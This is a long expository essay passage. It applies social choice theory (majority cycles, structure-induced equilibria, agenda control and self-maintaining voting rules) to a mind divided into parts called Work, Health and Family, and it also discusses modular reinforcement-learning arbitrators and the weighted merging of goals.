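To avoid contradicting itself, an assembly must therefore sometimes overrule most of its members. The parts could vote only on the reasons and accept whatever follows, but then the person stays late even though two of the three parts object. If they instead vote only on whether to stay late, the person goes home, but no majority supports a set of reasons for going. Whoever chooses which questions go to a vote may therefore determine whether the person stays late.

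This undermines Hobbes's claim that counting votes is enough to give a group one voice. He wanted the members to accept the representative's words as their own, but here the majority's decisions are inconsistent when taken together. That doesn't justify his preference for a single ruler, because a more elaborate procedure could still produce consistent decisions, but the parts would have to accept more than majority rule.

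### A dictator for learning machines

Computer scientists have faced the same problem when building an agent from separate parts. In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Some programs divide the work among modules, each of which learns from its own rewards. In one test world, a simulated rabbit has to find food and avoid a wolf, and a separate module learns each task. The rabbit can move in only one direction at a time, so the program needs a way to decide between the modules.

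One solution is to add up the modules' values. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Russell and Zimdars (2003), describes a central arbitrator that receives each module's value for every action and picks the action with the highest total. This works well if the modules measure value in the same units. Suppose the food module assigns 3 to going left and 1 to going right, while the wolf module assigns them 1 and 2. Left wins by 4 to 3. If the wolf module's programmer had made its rewards ten times as large, right would win by 21 to 13, although neither module's ranking would have changed.

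Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, argued that modules may have goals that conflict and can't be compared on one scale. They treated the agent as a society of modules and used Arrow's reasoning to show that no way of combining the modules' preferences has all the properties a designer would want. They proposed dropping Arrow's ban on dictators and adding a "benevolent dictator," a special module that decides which of the others to follow, but they didn't specify how it should decide.

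Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, built such a module. Their arbitrator has its own reward, which depends on how well the rabbit eats and survives, and it learns which module to put in charge in each situation. When the wolf is near, it puts the wolf module in charge, and otherwise the food module. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, an agent that added up the modules' values did worse, while their own agent did as well as before.

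Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021) point out in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning* that putting one module in charge at a time can miss good compromises. Suppose one module assigns three actions values of 10, 8 and 0, and the other assigns them 0, 8 and 10. The second action would suit both fairly well, but neither module would choose it. Gupta and colleagues therefore built an arbitrator that learns how much weight to give each module in each situation and adds up the weighted values. The arbitrator still learns from a single reward for the whole agent.

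In both designs, the modules keep their own aims, but the arbitrator's reward serves as the overriding goal. The programmer must decide in advance how much a meal is worth compared with another moment of safety. The programmer thereby supplies the common standard that the modules lack, which avoids Arrow's problem. A person who appointed a Planner to choose between Work, Health and Family would also need such a standard, and the three parts might disagree about it as much as they disagree about how to divide the hours.

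Other designers have kept the vote. *Dynamic value alignment through preference aggregation of multiple objectives* (2023) puts a voting stage inside a learning agent, so that the agent combines its conflicting objectives explicitly instead of working out a balance on its own. The choice of voting rule determines which of Arrow's conditions the agent gives up. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), designers usually make that choice without stating it.

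## Procedures that stop the cycling

Real legislatures decide by majority vote, but they don't keep cycling from one law to another. In 1979 the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle attributed this to their procedures, which keep many proposals that could defeat an existing policy from reaching a vote. A legislature divides its members into committees and gives each committee a jurisdiction, such as farming or defence. It also restricts amendments. Under a *germaneness rule*, for example, members can amend a farm bill only by changing something about farming.

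Shepsle called the result a *structure-induced equilibrium*, an outcome that is stable only because procedures limit which alternatives people can propose against it. He used legislative terms but meant the theory to cover other organizations too.

### One issue at a time

Suppose Work, Health and Family have to settle how many hours a week the person spends on exercise and on overtime. Family wants no hours spent on either, so its ideal is (0, 0). Health wants six hours of exercise and accepts two of overtime to pay for the gym, so its ideal is (6, 2). Work wants six hours of overtime and accepts two of exercise to keep the person alert, so its ideal is (2, 6). Each part prefers plans closer to its ideal, in straight-line distance on a graph.

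If the parts can propose any plan, nothing is stable, because for every plan there is another that two of them prefer. This changes if each proposal may alter only one of the two numbers. On exercise, the parts' favourites are 0, 2 and 6 hours, so two hours wins, as the middle bedtime did earlier. On overtime, the middle favourite is Health's, also two hours. The parts therefore settle at (2, 2), whichever issue they take first and whatever plan they start from.

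Health and Work would both prefer (2.5, 2.5) to (2, 2), because it is about 3.5 from each of their ideals instead of 4. But that plan changes two issues at once, so neither can propose it. They can't reach it by changing one issue at a time either, because Work and Family would vote down the extra exercise, and Health and Family would vote down the extra overtime.

They could try trading votes, with Work supporting more exercise this evening and Health supporting more overtime afterwards. Shepsle and Barry Weingast argued in 1981 that such trades are unreliable because a legislature has no court to enforce them. Once Health has its extra exercise, the plan is (2.5, 2), and the promised overtime would increase the plan's distance from Health's ideal from 3.50 to 3.54. Health therefore has a reason to break its promise, which gives Work a reason not to go first.

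Health gains very little by breaking its promise, though. Suppose the parts start again from (2, 2) every week, each part's loss is its distance from its ideal, and one broken promise ends the trading for good. Health then keeps its promise at any discount factor above about 0.07. Patience, which helped the parts keep their agreements in earlier examples, here helps two of them get around the rule that protects the third.

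The equilibrium also requires each vote to concern a single issue, and the parts must respect a division into issues that somebody has made in advance. On each issue, every part must have one favourite option and like others less the further they are from it. Douglas Dion found in *The Robustness of the Structure-Induced Equilibrium* (1992) that weakening almost any of the theory's assumptions can remove the equilibrium.

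One awkward preference can make the parts cycle on exercise alone, and a rule that separates exercise from overtime then doesn't help. Suppose Family still likes no exercise best, but prefers six hours at a club that takes children to two hours of solitary running. Work and Health then prefer two hours to none, Health and Family prefer six to two, and Family and Work prefer none to six.

Some departures from the original theory preserve stability. In *The Existence of Institutional Equilibria and the Possibility of Manipulation*, Fain shows that equilibria still exist when a committee's chairman can tie issues together, as long as the final result must lie on a line through the existing policy. If a chairman insisted that exercise and overtime rise or fall by the same amount, the parts would move from (2, 2) to (4, 4) and stop there, but the chairman would have chosen which stable result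 they got.

### Disagreement about procedures

People who want different outcomes will also want different procedures if they can see which procedure leads to which outcome. Riker (1980), in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*, described institutions as "congealed tastes" and "unstable constants." On this view, Shepsle's procedures stop majorities from cycling among policies only until majorities start cycling among procedures.

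A group must choose how to divide a decision into issues. *Majority rule outcomes and the structure of debate* (Feld and Grofman, 1988) gives the example of a university department hiring a colleague. The department might first choose between junior and senior candidates, and then between theorists and empirical researchers. It might instead vote on the candidates' politics and on whether they study big questions or practical ones. Either method gives a definite result, but the two can favour different people. Feld and Grofman suspect that this explains some of the haggling over procedure at faculty meetings.

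Work, Health and Family could likewise vote first on the total number of hours and then on how far exercise should exceed overtime, instead of voting on exercise and overtime themselves. Their favourite totals are 8, 8 and 0, so they choose the middle value, 8. For the difference, Work wants −4, Health 4 and Family 0, so they choose 0. The resulting plan is (4, 4), or four hours of each. The table includes a more unusual way to divide the question, which gives a third result.

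| First vote | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise | Overtime | (2, 2) |
| Exercise plus overtime | Exercise minus overtime | (4, 4) |
| Twice exercise plus overtime | Twice overtime minus exercise | (4, 2) |

If the parts vote on which division to use, Health and Work prefer the second to the first, because (4, 4) is closer to both their ideals than (2, 2). Health and Family prefer the third to the second. But Work and Family prefer the first to the third, which completes the cycle. Feld and Grofman report that the possible results always cycle when there are three voters, and conjecture that the same is true of larger groups.

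They still recommend deciding one issue at a time. If any option can beat all the others, the method finds it, and otherwise it picks something fairly central. With many voters, different divisions usually give similar results, so the choice of division may not be worth disputing. With three voters, the choice matters more. By choosing the division, Health could get about (4.1, 2.4), which is 1.9 from its ideal instead of 4. Family can do no better than (2, 2), the result of the division that looked most natural, so Family would have picked that division.

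### Why rules last anyway

Shepsle and Weingast replied to Riker in 1981 that groups seldom use simple majority rule to change their rules. They added that those in charge may punish people who try to change the rules and fail, whereas in the theory of cycles proposals carry no penalty. The old rules also usually stay in force if reform fails, as the Articles of Confederation would have if the states had not ratified the United States Constitution. New rules must therefore beat the old ones, which eliminates many alternatives.

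These replies explain why procedures change less often than policies might, but they are weaker when a majority ignores the procedure for changing procedures. Cox and McCubbins (1993), in *Bonding, Structure and the Stability of Political Parties*, discuss three further reasons why even such a majority might hold back. Its members may not know what policies a new rule would bring, and they may belong to a party that can expel them. Building a new coalition also takes effort.

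Cox and McCubbins consider the party most important. Democrats in the House of Representatives had to support their party's choices for Speaker and for committee seats. A member who lost party membership would also lose committee posts and years of seniority, which gave members a reason to comply. The British prime minister John Major used a similar threat in 1993, when rebels in his party helped defeat him on the Maastricht Treaty. He turned the question into a vote of confidence, which put the government at risk, and the rebels returned to supporting him.

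No club outside the person can expel Work, so that reason doesn't apply to a mind. The other two do, but explanations based on the difficulty of forming coalitions are hard to test. Cox and McCubbins note critics' complaint that one can always call the difficulty high when nothing changes and low when something does.

Shepsle later gave up part of his original view, admitting in *The Rules of the Game* (2016) that it explained little about where rules come from or how long they last, and that it assumed people obey them. He contrasts that view with the work of Andrew Schotter and Randall Calvert, who treat the rules themselves as an equilibrium, much as Hardin treated a constitution as a convention that people keep because others keep it.

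Shepsle (2005), in *Rational Choice Institutionalism*, illustrates the idea with children playing baseball next to a creek. They usually let the runner advance one extra base when the ball lands in the creek. But if the boy who owns the bat and ball wants it to count as a home run, the others may agree because he might otherwise take his equipment home. The usual rule therefore lasts only while nobody who can stop the game wants a different one.

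Shepsle's political examples show how quickly a majority can set a rule aside. In January 1890, Republicans had a narrow majority in the House of Representatives, but too few of them were present to make a quorum, the minimum attendance for doing business. Democrats would demand a roll call and then keep silent when the clerk read their names. On one vote, 163 members answered and 165 sat silent. The Speaker, Thomas Reed, had the doors locked and told the clerk to record the silent members as present. No House rule allowed this, but a majority of those voting backed him, and the House wrote the practice into its rules a few weeks later.

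Shepsle concludes that a self-governing group cannot commit itself to its own rules: "There is no bond to post, no hostage to give." Cox and McCubbins would answer that a party can supply the bond. They disagree partly about where the group's boundary lies, since the party is outside the legislature but consists of its members. Muthoo and Shepsle (2017), in *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change*, ask whether rules that people can break, reinterpret and revise are too unstable a basis for studying institutions at all.

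I think whether the one-issue rule holds depends on what the parts expect to happen after a breach. At the Sunday review, Health and Work could use their majority to suspend the rule and adopt (2.5, 2.5). But the next week Family could offer Work (1, 3), which both would prefer to (2.5, 2.5). That would leave Health 5.1 from its ideal, worse off than under the rule. If Health expects this outcome every week from then on, it does better to keep the rule as long as its discount factor is at least 0.3.

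Health might instead expect to be left out only half the time. In the other weeks, Family would join Health in adopting (3, 1) at Work's expense. Health's average distance from its ideal would then be about 4.1, barely worse than the 4 it has under the rule, and it would need a discount factor of nearly 0.8 to resist suspending the rule. If Health were confident of ending up in the winning majority, it would have no reason to keep the rule. Weingast and Shepsle had argued more generally, in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, that an arrangement that lasts without an outside enforcer is either self-enforcing or has some enforcement built into it, which may be hard to see.

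### Whoever writes the proposals

Separating the issues also gives power to whichever part controls the proposals on an issue. Suppose the person gets no exercise at present, and only Health may propose a number of hours, which the others must accept or reject. Work would like two hours and dislikes zero and four equally, so Health can get just under four. If the person already exercises for five hours, Health can keep it there by proposing nothing. Work and Family would both like to reduce the number to two, but they can't propose it.

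Under Shepsle's germaneness rule, Work could amend Health's proposal to two hours, but it could do nothing while Health made no proposal. Congressional committees can propose bills and block them, but Shepsle and Weingast point out in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* that other members can amend what a committee proposes or force a blocked bill out of it. It was therefore puzzling that committees still seemed powerful. Shepsle and Weingast found part of the answer in the conference committee, which writes a compromise when the House and the Senate pass different versions of a bill. Each chamber must then accept the compromise or reject it, without changes.

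Even without amendments, a part that controls a single issue has limited power. Once Health has its four hours of exercise, Work and Family will vote against any more. But if only Health can make proposals, and a proposal can combine exercise with overtime, Health can get all it wants from parts that don't look ahead. It first proposes (5, 5), which Work prefers to (2, 2), and then (6, 2), which Family prefers to (5, 5). If Family controlled the agenda instead, it could get its own ideal in three votes by proposing (5, 5), (0, 7) and then (0, 0).

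Earlier theories concluded that an agenda setter has much less power over voters who can work out where a series of votes is heading. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) argued that these theories underestimated the setter's power because they considered only one type of agenda, and that ordinary parliamentary practice allows others.

Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, go further with a model in which the setter chooses each proposal after seeing the last vote, rather than announcing the whole agenda beforehand. The voters look ahead, and the setter cannot promise what she will propose later. She still gets her favourite outcome, or something very close to it, if she can make enough proposals and the options meet a condition called *manipulability*. The condition is that for every option except her favourite, there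 is another that both she and a majority prefer.

The earlier division of 42 hours shows why looking ahead may not help. Each part starts with 14, and Work can make two proposals. If the equal split were still in place at the last vote, Work would offer 15 hours to one other part, say Family, and keep 27. Family would accept, and Health would get nothing. So Work proposes that plan in the first vote. Family can see that if the plan passes, Work's final proposal will be 41 hours for itself, one for Health and none for Family, so it votes no. Health votes yes, although the plan gives it nothing, because it correctly expects to end up with one hour if the plan passes and none if it fails.

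Exercise and overtime also meet the condition if Health controls the agenda and has a vote. Health then needs only one other part's vote, and for any plan except (6, 2) there is another plan that Health and at least one other part prefer. The table shows, to the nearest tenth of an hour, where far-sighted parts end up if they start at (2, 2).

| Proposals Health can make | Final plan | Distance from Health's ideal |
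|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 2) | 4.0 |
| One | (4.8, 3.2) | 1.7 |
| Two | (5.5, 1.8) | 0.5 |
| Three | (5.8, 2.2) | 0.2 |

Health gets almost everything it wants with three proposals, even though it always needs another part's vote to act. In that sense, a part that alone sets the agenda rules without appearing to. A person could sincerely describe this arrangement as majority rule among equals while living by the preferences of whichever part drafts the proposals.

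Keeping the issues apart prevents this, because a decision on a single issue is not manipulable unless the setter already wants what the middle voter wants. Ali and colleagues find that decisions on three or more issues together are almost always manipulable, so a setter gains by tying a settled matter to a disputed one. Side payments, such as a Saturday morning off in return for a vote, also make any decision manipulable unless somebody has a veto.

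The setter's power also depends on a deadline. Other researchers have found that when talks can continue forever, the power to reconsider severely limits the setter, because she can't make any proposal the last one. Work therefore does very well in a Sunday review that always ends at ten and in which it makes every proposal. Its position would be weaker if each part could make proposals, or if any part could reopen the plan during the week, but the arguments would take longer.

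### Drawing lots

A lottery removes the agenda. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), Toby Newberry and Toby Ord propose one for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Such a person imagines a parliament where each theory has seats in proportion to how likely it seems to be true. The delegates bargain and then vote, and under *proportional chances voting* each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Even a small minority has some chance of winning, which gives it something to bargain with.

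If Work, Health and Family each cast one ballot and one were drawn at random, each part's favourite plan would have a one-in-three chance. A single ballot decides, so there are no majority votes to cycle and the order of proposals doesn't matter. But the lottery always picks one part's extreme. On average, its choice would be 4.2 from Family's ideal and 4.0 from each of the others'. All three would do better with a compromise of about (2.7, 2.7), which is 3.8 from Family's ideal and 3.4 from each of the others'.

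If the parts could trust one another, they would all vote for the compromise and it would be certain to win. But each could gain by secretly voting for its own favourite. If Family did this, it would have one chance in three of getting (0, 0), which would cut its average distance from 3.8 to 2.5. The others face the same temptation, and if all three give in, they are back to drawing lots among extremes. The lottery stops the cycling but leaves the parts with the problem they had in the weekly game between Work and Family.

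The parts also have to accept the result of the draw. The part that wants to work might lose on Sunday, then argue on Monday that circumstances have changed enough to justify another draw. A die can choose a plan for the week, but some other part has to get the person to follow it.

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021), Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman built learning agents that choose actions by a vote among moral theories. They tested the agents in simple simulated versions of the trolley problem, in which the only way to save several people is to do something that kills someone else. In one method, a voter for each theory learned to vote for and against the available actions, with a penalty for each vote. This method could miss a compromise that was nearly as good as the best option by both theories' standards. Their other method rescaled each theory's preferences to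 vary by the same amount and then added them up, weighted by how likely each theory seemed. Rankings based on sums can't cycle, and this method could find compromises. But it treats the theories' preferences as equally strong, and someone who holds a theory on which far more is at stake has no reason to accept that.

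## Who may change the rules

A part that has no reason to accept a decision rule will try to replace it. Work, Health and Family therefore need a way to decide whether to change their rule, and the simplest is to use the rule they already have. A rule is *self-maintaining* if a group that uses it to vote on whether to replace it would keep it. Riker expected majorities to cycle among procedures as they do among policies, but other researchers have worked out which rules would survive such a vote.

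Until 2000, school bonds in California needed two-thirds of the vote, but voters could change that requirement through a ballot proposition, which needed only a simple majority. Proposition 39 lowered the requirement to 55 percent. It passed with 53.4 percent, which would not be enough to pass a school bond even under the new rule. Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, call such an arrangement inherently unstable and ask which rules a group would keep.

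### When every vote counts the same

In their model, a group will vote yes or no on whether to make changes. Nobody knows yet which side they will be on, but each voter has a known chance of favouring change, and each wants to get their way as often as possible. The rule is the number of yes votes a change needs. It is self-maintaining if no other number would get enough votes under the current rule to replace it.

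If all voters are equally likely to favour change, simple majority is the only self-maintaining rule, apart from a variant in even-sized groups that lets a tied vote pass. This is true even if each voter favours change only 1 percent of the time. Such cautious voters still don't want a high threshold, because the threshold matters only when the group is split, and each voter is more likely to be on the larger side of a split. If two of five voters want a change, for example, each voter has a 60 percent chance of being among the three who don't.

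Majority rule can fail to survive a vote on the rules when voters differ in how often they favour change. Suppose that four cautious voters favour change 1 percent of the time and six eager voters favour it 99 percent of the time. Under majority rule a change needs six votes, so the eager voters can lower the threshold to four, the level they prefer. The four cautious voters then have enough votes to raise it again. Only thresholds of seven and eight survive, and the eager voters are too few to lower them.

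Some groups have no self-maintaining threshold. In one of Barberà and Jackson's examples, three voters favour change half the time, a fourth three-eighths of the time and a fifth three-sixteenths. If a change needs three votes, the first three voters lower the threshold to two. The other two then have enough votes to raise it back to three.

Work, Health and Family would never vote to replace majority rule. Lowering the threshold from two votes to one would matter only when exactly one part wanted a change, and would help only that part. At most one of the three can expect to be the lone supporter in more than half of those cases, so the proposal can't get two votes. Raising the threshold to three would matter only when exactly one part objected, and would help only the objector, so it fails for the same reason.

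### When votes may count unequally

Barberà and Jackson compared only rules that treat all voters alike. Koray (2000), in *Self-selective social choice functions verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorems*, dropped that restriction and allowed any number of options. He required a rule to treat all options alike and to pick any option that is everyone's favourite. In his model, voters rank competing rules by what each would choose. Koray proved that, among these rules, only a dictatorship selects itself whatever the voters' preferences and whichever rules compete with it.

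*Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* (Koray and Slinko, 2006) gives an example of a points system that selects a different rule when it is used to choose among voting rules. In the version below, the voters are Work, Health and Family, and the options are five plans, *a* to *e*.

| Points | Work | Health | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a | a | e |
| 3 | b | b | b |
| 2 | c | c | c |
| 1 | d | d | d |
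| 0 | e | e | a |

Plan *b* wins with 9 points to 8 for *a*. Someone then proposes that Work should decide alone. Work would choose *a*, which Health also prefers to *b*, so both rank Work's dictatorship above the points system. With two rules on the ballot, each part's first choice gets 1 point and its second gets none, so dictatorship wins by 2 to 1.

Health makes a poor bargain here, because it wins one decision by giving Work control of every later one, but Koray's voters don't consider later decisions. Koray and Slinko object instead that a rule has to select itself even against "most ridiculous rules which no society will ever contemplate using," such as one that picks a plan everybody likes less than another. If a constitution bars such rivals from the ballot, some rules other than dictatorship select themselves.

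Most referendums on voting systems put the current rule against one rival at a time. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (Hermida-Rivera and Kerman, 2025) proved that even with this restriction, dictatorship is still the only rule meeting Koray's conditions that selects itself. The exception is when voters' preferences always leave one option that beats every other by a majority. Majority rule then selects itself, and it is the only rule that does so while meeting Koray's conditions and treating voters alike.

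Lotteries offer another exception. *Self-Equivalent Voting Rules* (Hermida-Rivera, 2025) considers rules that treat all voters equally and all options equally, never pick an option that everyone likes less than another, and never make an option less likely to win because voters have come to like it more. If a society uses such a rule to decide whether to replace that rule, the only one it will always keep is drawing one voter at random and letting that voter decide. This is the one-ballot lottery that always chose one part's extreme position in the dispute between Work, Health and Family over exercise and overtime. Hermida-Rivera concludes that a society that wants stability and a different democratic rule must use another rule to decide whether to change it.

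### Three voters and a tie

Gafni's *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025, revised 2026) combines the two approaches. As in Barberà and Jackson's model, voters judge a rule by how often they expect to get their way in future yes-or-no decisions, but here the rules may give voters unequal power. Gafni had in mind decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), online groups that run on shared software and whose members vote with tokens.

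A *belief* in Gafni's model assigns a probability to every possible pattern of yes and no votes, and all voters share the same belief. Suppose Work, Health and Family each vote yes or no independently and with even odds, so all eight patterns are equally likely. Under majority rule, a part loses only when both others vote against it. This happens in two of the eight patterns, so each part gets its way 75 percent of the time.

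| What a proposal needs to pass | Work gets its way | Health gets its way | Family gets its way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two parts | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Both Work and Health | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Either Work or Health | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Work and one other part | 87.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| All three parts | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Work alone | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose the parts use majority rule and vote on whether to replace it with a rule that requires the consent of both Work and Health. Family votes no. Work and Health get their way 75 percent of the time under either rule, so they are indifferent, and the result depends on what indifferent voters do.

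Gafni considers two assumptions about how indifferent voters behave. Under *status-quo precedence*, they keep the old rule. Under *worst-case tie-breaking*, they may vote either way, so a rule is self-maintaining only if it survives however they vote. He thinks the first assumption suits the short term, since people tend to favor what they have. He thinks the second suits the long term because, given enough time, ties may be broken in any way.

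With worst-case ties, majority rule fails, and two votes can turn it into a dictatorship. Work and Health might first agree to let either of them pass a proposal alone, because this too leaves them at 75 percent. Work can then vote alone to make itself the only voter, which raises its figure to 100 percent. After that, Work will never vote for another rule, because any other would sometimes go against it.

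Gafni proved that this weakness is general. Among rules under which unanimous votes prevail and an extra yes vote never defeats a proposal, only dictatorship maintains itself. The result assumes that voters' preferences are independent and equally likely to go either way, and that voters who are indifferent between two rules may vote to switch. His proof takes the largest group that can pass a proposal on its own, but only if every member votes for it. If the group is a single voter and the rule isn't already a dictatorship, that voter can create one. If the group is larger, Gafni constructs a new rule under which two members break even and any other members gain, so the group may vote for it.

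If each voter must have a fixed weight and proposals need more than half the total, the rule that requires Work and one other part also survives. Only dictatorship by Work would suit Work as well or better. Work would need a second vote to adopt it, and neither Health nor Family would agree, because each would fall from 62.5 to 50 percent.

If parts that are indifferent between two rules vote to keep the old one, majority voting among three parts survives any vote to replace it, whatever the parts believe. Two parts that agree already win every time, so a new rule can help them only when they disagree. One then gains what the other loses, so they never both strictly prefer the new rule. Gafni found that the rules that survive under every belief are dictatorship, majority voting among three voters, and rules that give one voter a veto but require a partner from a fixed list. He notes that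 Azrieli and Kim (2016), in *On the self-(in)stability of weighted majority rules*, had reached the same class of rules from different assumptions.

Majority rule is less secure in larger groups. If five voters decide by majority and each says yes or no with even odds, each gets their way 68.75 percent of the time. Any three of them could raise their own figure to 75 percent by taking the vote away from the other two, and they have the majority to do it. Barberà and Jackson's conclusion that majority rule is stable therefore depends on barring proals for unequal rules. Work, Health and Family don't need that restriction if a tie keeps the old rule, but a person with five parts would.

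Gafni suggests that his results help explain why power in DAOs is so concentrated. He cites research on four large DAOs where the three or four biggest token holders could decide almost every vote by voting together. But his model leaves out the fact that people can also buy tokens, so the concentration may have little to do with votes on the rules.

Gafni also shows that for any rule with fixed weights, even one that would otherwise fail, some shared belief would sustain it. If everyone is thinking mainly about one coming decision, they vote on the rule much as they would on the decision itself, and those who like the result under the present rule can block a change.

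### Voters who look ahead

Health might refuse to let either part pass proposals alone if it could foresee the result. Whichever part acted first would become dictator, with 100 percent, and the other would fall to 50 percent. A part that expected to act second would vote no. Both would still expect 75 percent only if each had an even chance of acting first.

Gafni models this kind of foresight by assuming that voters judge a change by the rule it eventually leads to. Every rule that was stable with status-quo precedence remains stable, and others may become stable too. He used a computer to check every rule with fixed weights for groups of up to five voters (there are 11 such rules for three voters and 1,683 for five). With four and five voters, foresight made additional rules stable, and some of these served the group better than the rules that were stable without it. He has no general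 result for larger groups. Like the other models, his also assumes that the group will consider any change. In Li and colleagues' council, however, whether a rule survived could depend on who was allowed to propose changes.

Voters may care about making good decisions as well as getting their way. If Work, Health and Family each judge correctly 60 percent of the time, independently of one another, a majority of them is right 64.8 percent of the time. In an extension of his model, Gafni lets voters value both accuracy and their share of what the rulers take for themselves. If they care only about their share, one or two voters keep power. If they care only about accuracy, everyone keeps the vote, or all but one in an even-sized group. If they care about both, a large committee and a dictatorship can each be stable, and the outcome may depend on where the group starts. When voters are more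 accurate, a smaller committee is stable, because each extra member improves its decisions less.

### A separate rule for amendments

Many constitutions require more votes for an amendment than for an ordinary law. Barberà and Jackson proved that a group can always keep majority rule for ordinary decisions if changing it takes unanimous consent. On every decision, majority rule satisfies at least as many voters as any other rule would, so no alternative can make everyone better off, and at least one voter will refuse to switch. A lower threshold, such as two-thirds, is not always enough.

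Gafni extends this result to beliefs of every kind, provided the group has an odd number of voters and ties keep the old rule. But he also shows that a group would replace some ordinary rules even if amending them took a unanimous vote, such as a rule that all three parts must consent to every decision. If each part independently has even odds of supporting a proposal, majority rule would raise its chance of getting the outcome it wants from 62.5 to 75 percent, so all three would vote for the change. Gafni points to the Articles of Confederation, which gave way to a constitution that needed the approval of only nine of the thirteen American states. That case also shows the limits of amendment rules, because the Articles required all thirteen to consent to any change.

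But the parts might have good reason to keep their vetoes. The model counts an unwanted change as no worse than missing a wanted one. Under unanimity, Health misses a change it wants in three of the eight patterns and never has an unwanted one forced on it. Under majority rule, it misses a wanted change in one pattern and has an unwanted change forced on it in another. Health therefore does better with its veto if an unwanted change is more than twice as bad as a missed one, as it may well be when the change threatens its sleep.

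Gafni himself is doubtful about separate amendment rules. Ordinary votes usually control budgets, appointments and emergency powers, and he warns that whoever wins those votes can turn the higher rule into "a dead letter." A majority that can't abolish a court may still be able to choose its judges or cut its funds. The amendment rule also doesn't protect against a party large enough to satisfy it. Elster's example of genuine self-binding was the strong court Hungary's constitution-makers created in 1989–90. Marletta recounts in *An Economic Analysis of Constitutional Breakdown* that the Fidesz party later used its supermajority to rewrite the constitution and neutralize judicial oversight.

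### How long constitutions last

Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, estimate that half of democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 fail within 16 years. If the risk were the same every year, about 4 percent of those still in force would fail annually. Marletta cites a 2009 study by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton that put the average life of a national constitution, democratic or not, at less than twenty years.

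These figures don't show how many constitutions ended by their own rules and how many in a coup, so they can't confirm the voting models. Alberts and colleagues are more concerned with people who could wreck a constitution without winning a vote, such as a president who refuses to leave office. They argue that a constitution must be self-enforcing to last, so each side must be able to punish the other for breaking it. Many successful new democracies gave the old elite some protection against the majority, such as extra seats or an upper chamber. This makes votes count unequally, but it gives powerful losers a reason not to overthrow the system.

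### An agent that can rewrite its own rule

A state needs months of campaigning to change its constitution, but a person can adopt a new rule in an evening. If a person's parts, such as Work, Health and Family, decide by majority, they can protect an existing rule by treating a tie as a vote to keep it. In practice, a part that supports a change should have to name something it would gain, and "we might as well try it" would not be enough.

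The three parts could also refuse to consider any rule that gives one part more votes than another. But this refusal is a rule too, and two of them could vote to drop it. The political scientist Randall Calvert pointed out to Barberà and Jackson that one could add a rule for changing the amendment rule, then another for changing that one, and so on. The simplest way to end this series is to let the amendment rule govern changes to itself. If it requires the consent of all three parts, they can weaken it only by unanimous consent.

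Even then, Work and Health could get around Family's veto. Suppose changes to the rule need Family's consent at the Sunday review, while the ordinary timetable needs only two votes. Work and Health could book something every Sunday evening and call each week's arrangements temporary. Family would keep its veto but never have a chance to use it. The amendment rule therefore has to protect the review as well as the voting rule.

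A dictatorship of Work would be harder to vote out than any of these arrangements, but not necessarily secure. In the models, everyone carries out the result of the vote, whereas Work would depend on a body that Health can slow down. Rulers may also want something other than getting their way. Gafni mentions the Roman emperor Diocletian, who was ill and abdicated voluntarily.

Work would also have the credibility problem Myerson described, because it could change the rules at any time. In an article summarized in PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?*, Douglass North and Barry Weingast argue that people invest less under rules a sovereign can easily change than under the same rules when the sovereign can't easily change them.

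## Merging into one goal or keeping control divided

Work, Health and Family could also stop voting on rules and, instead of making Work a dictator, agree on a formula that gives each of them some weight. The person would apply the formula to every decision, so it would be a ruling goal. There is an argument from economics that any other arrangement is wasteful.

### The cost of divided control

Suppose Family controls Tuesday evenings and Work controls Saturday mornings. An extra hour at the desk on Tuesday would benefit Work by 4 and harm Family by 1. On Saturday it would benefit Work by only 1 and harm Family by 3. Family refuses the Tuesday hour, and Work takes the Saturday hour. If the person worked the extra hour on Tuesday instead, Work would be better off by 3 and Family by 2.

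They miss this improvement because nobody compares the two days. A person who counted a loss to Family as heavily as an equal gain to Work would work late on Tuesday and rest on Saturday. Counting Family's losses twice as heavily would lead to the same choices, as long as the person used the same rate on both days.

Economists call an arrangement *Pareto-optimal*, or efficient, if no alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove that efficient plans always have weights behind them. Imagine plotting every complete plan for the person's life as a point on a graph, with Work's expected utility on one axis and Family's on the other. The parts can toss a coin between any two plans, which gives them the points on the line between those two, so the plans fill a shape without dents. At any point on the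 shape's upper-right edge, one can draw a straight line that touches the shape without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, for which the plan at that point maximizes

*w*₁ × (Work's expected utility) + *w*₂ × (Family's expected utility).

The converse is also true, except that it can fail if one weight is zero, because the person might then harm the ignored part without benefiting the other.

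The economist John Harsanyi showed that if the parts also share the same beliefs, the weights on their goals stay fixed whatever happens. A coalition of expected-utility maximizers therefore behaves as if it had a single goal when its members agree about the facts and waste nothing.

The result leaves the choice of weights open. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, points out that serving one party and ignoring the other is also efficient, so efficiency alone doesn't protect Family. The result also describes only what the coalition does, so three parts that kept their vetoes and agreed on an efficient plan would satisfy it as well as a merged agent would. An argument for merging needs the further premise that parts with separate powers will usually fail to agree on such a plan.

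### The pizza committee gives up its vetoes

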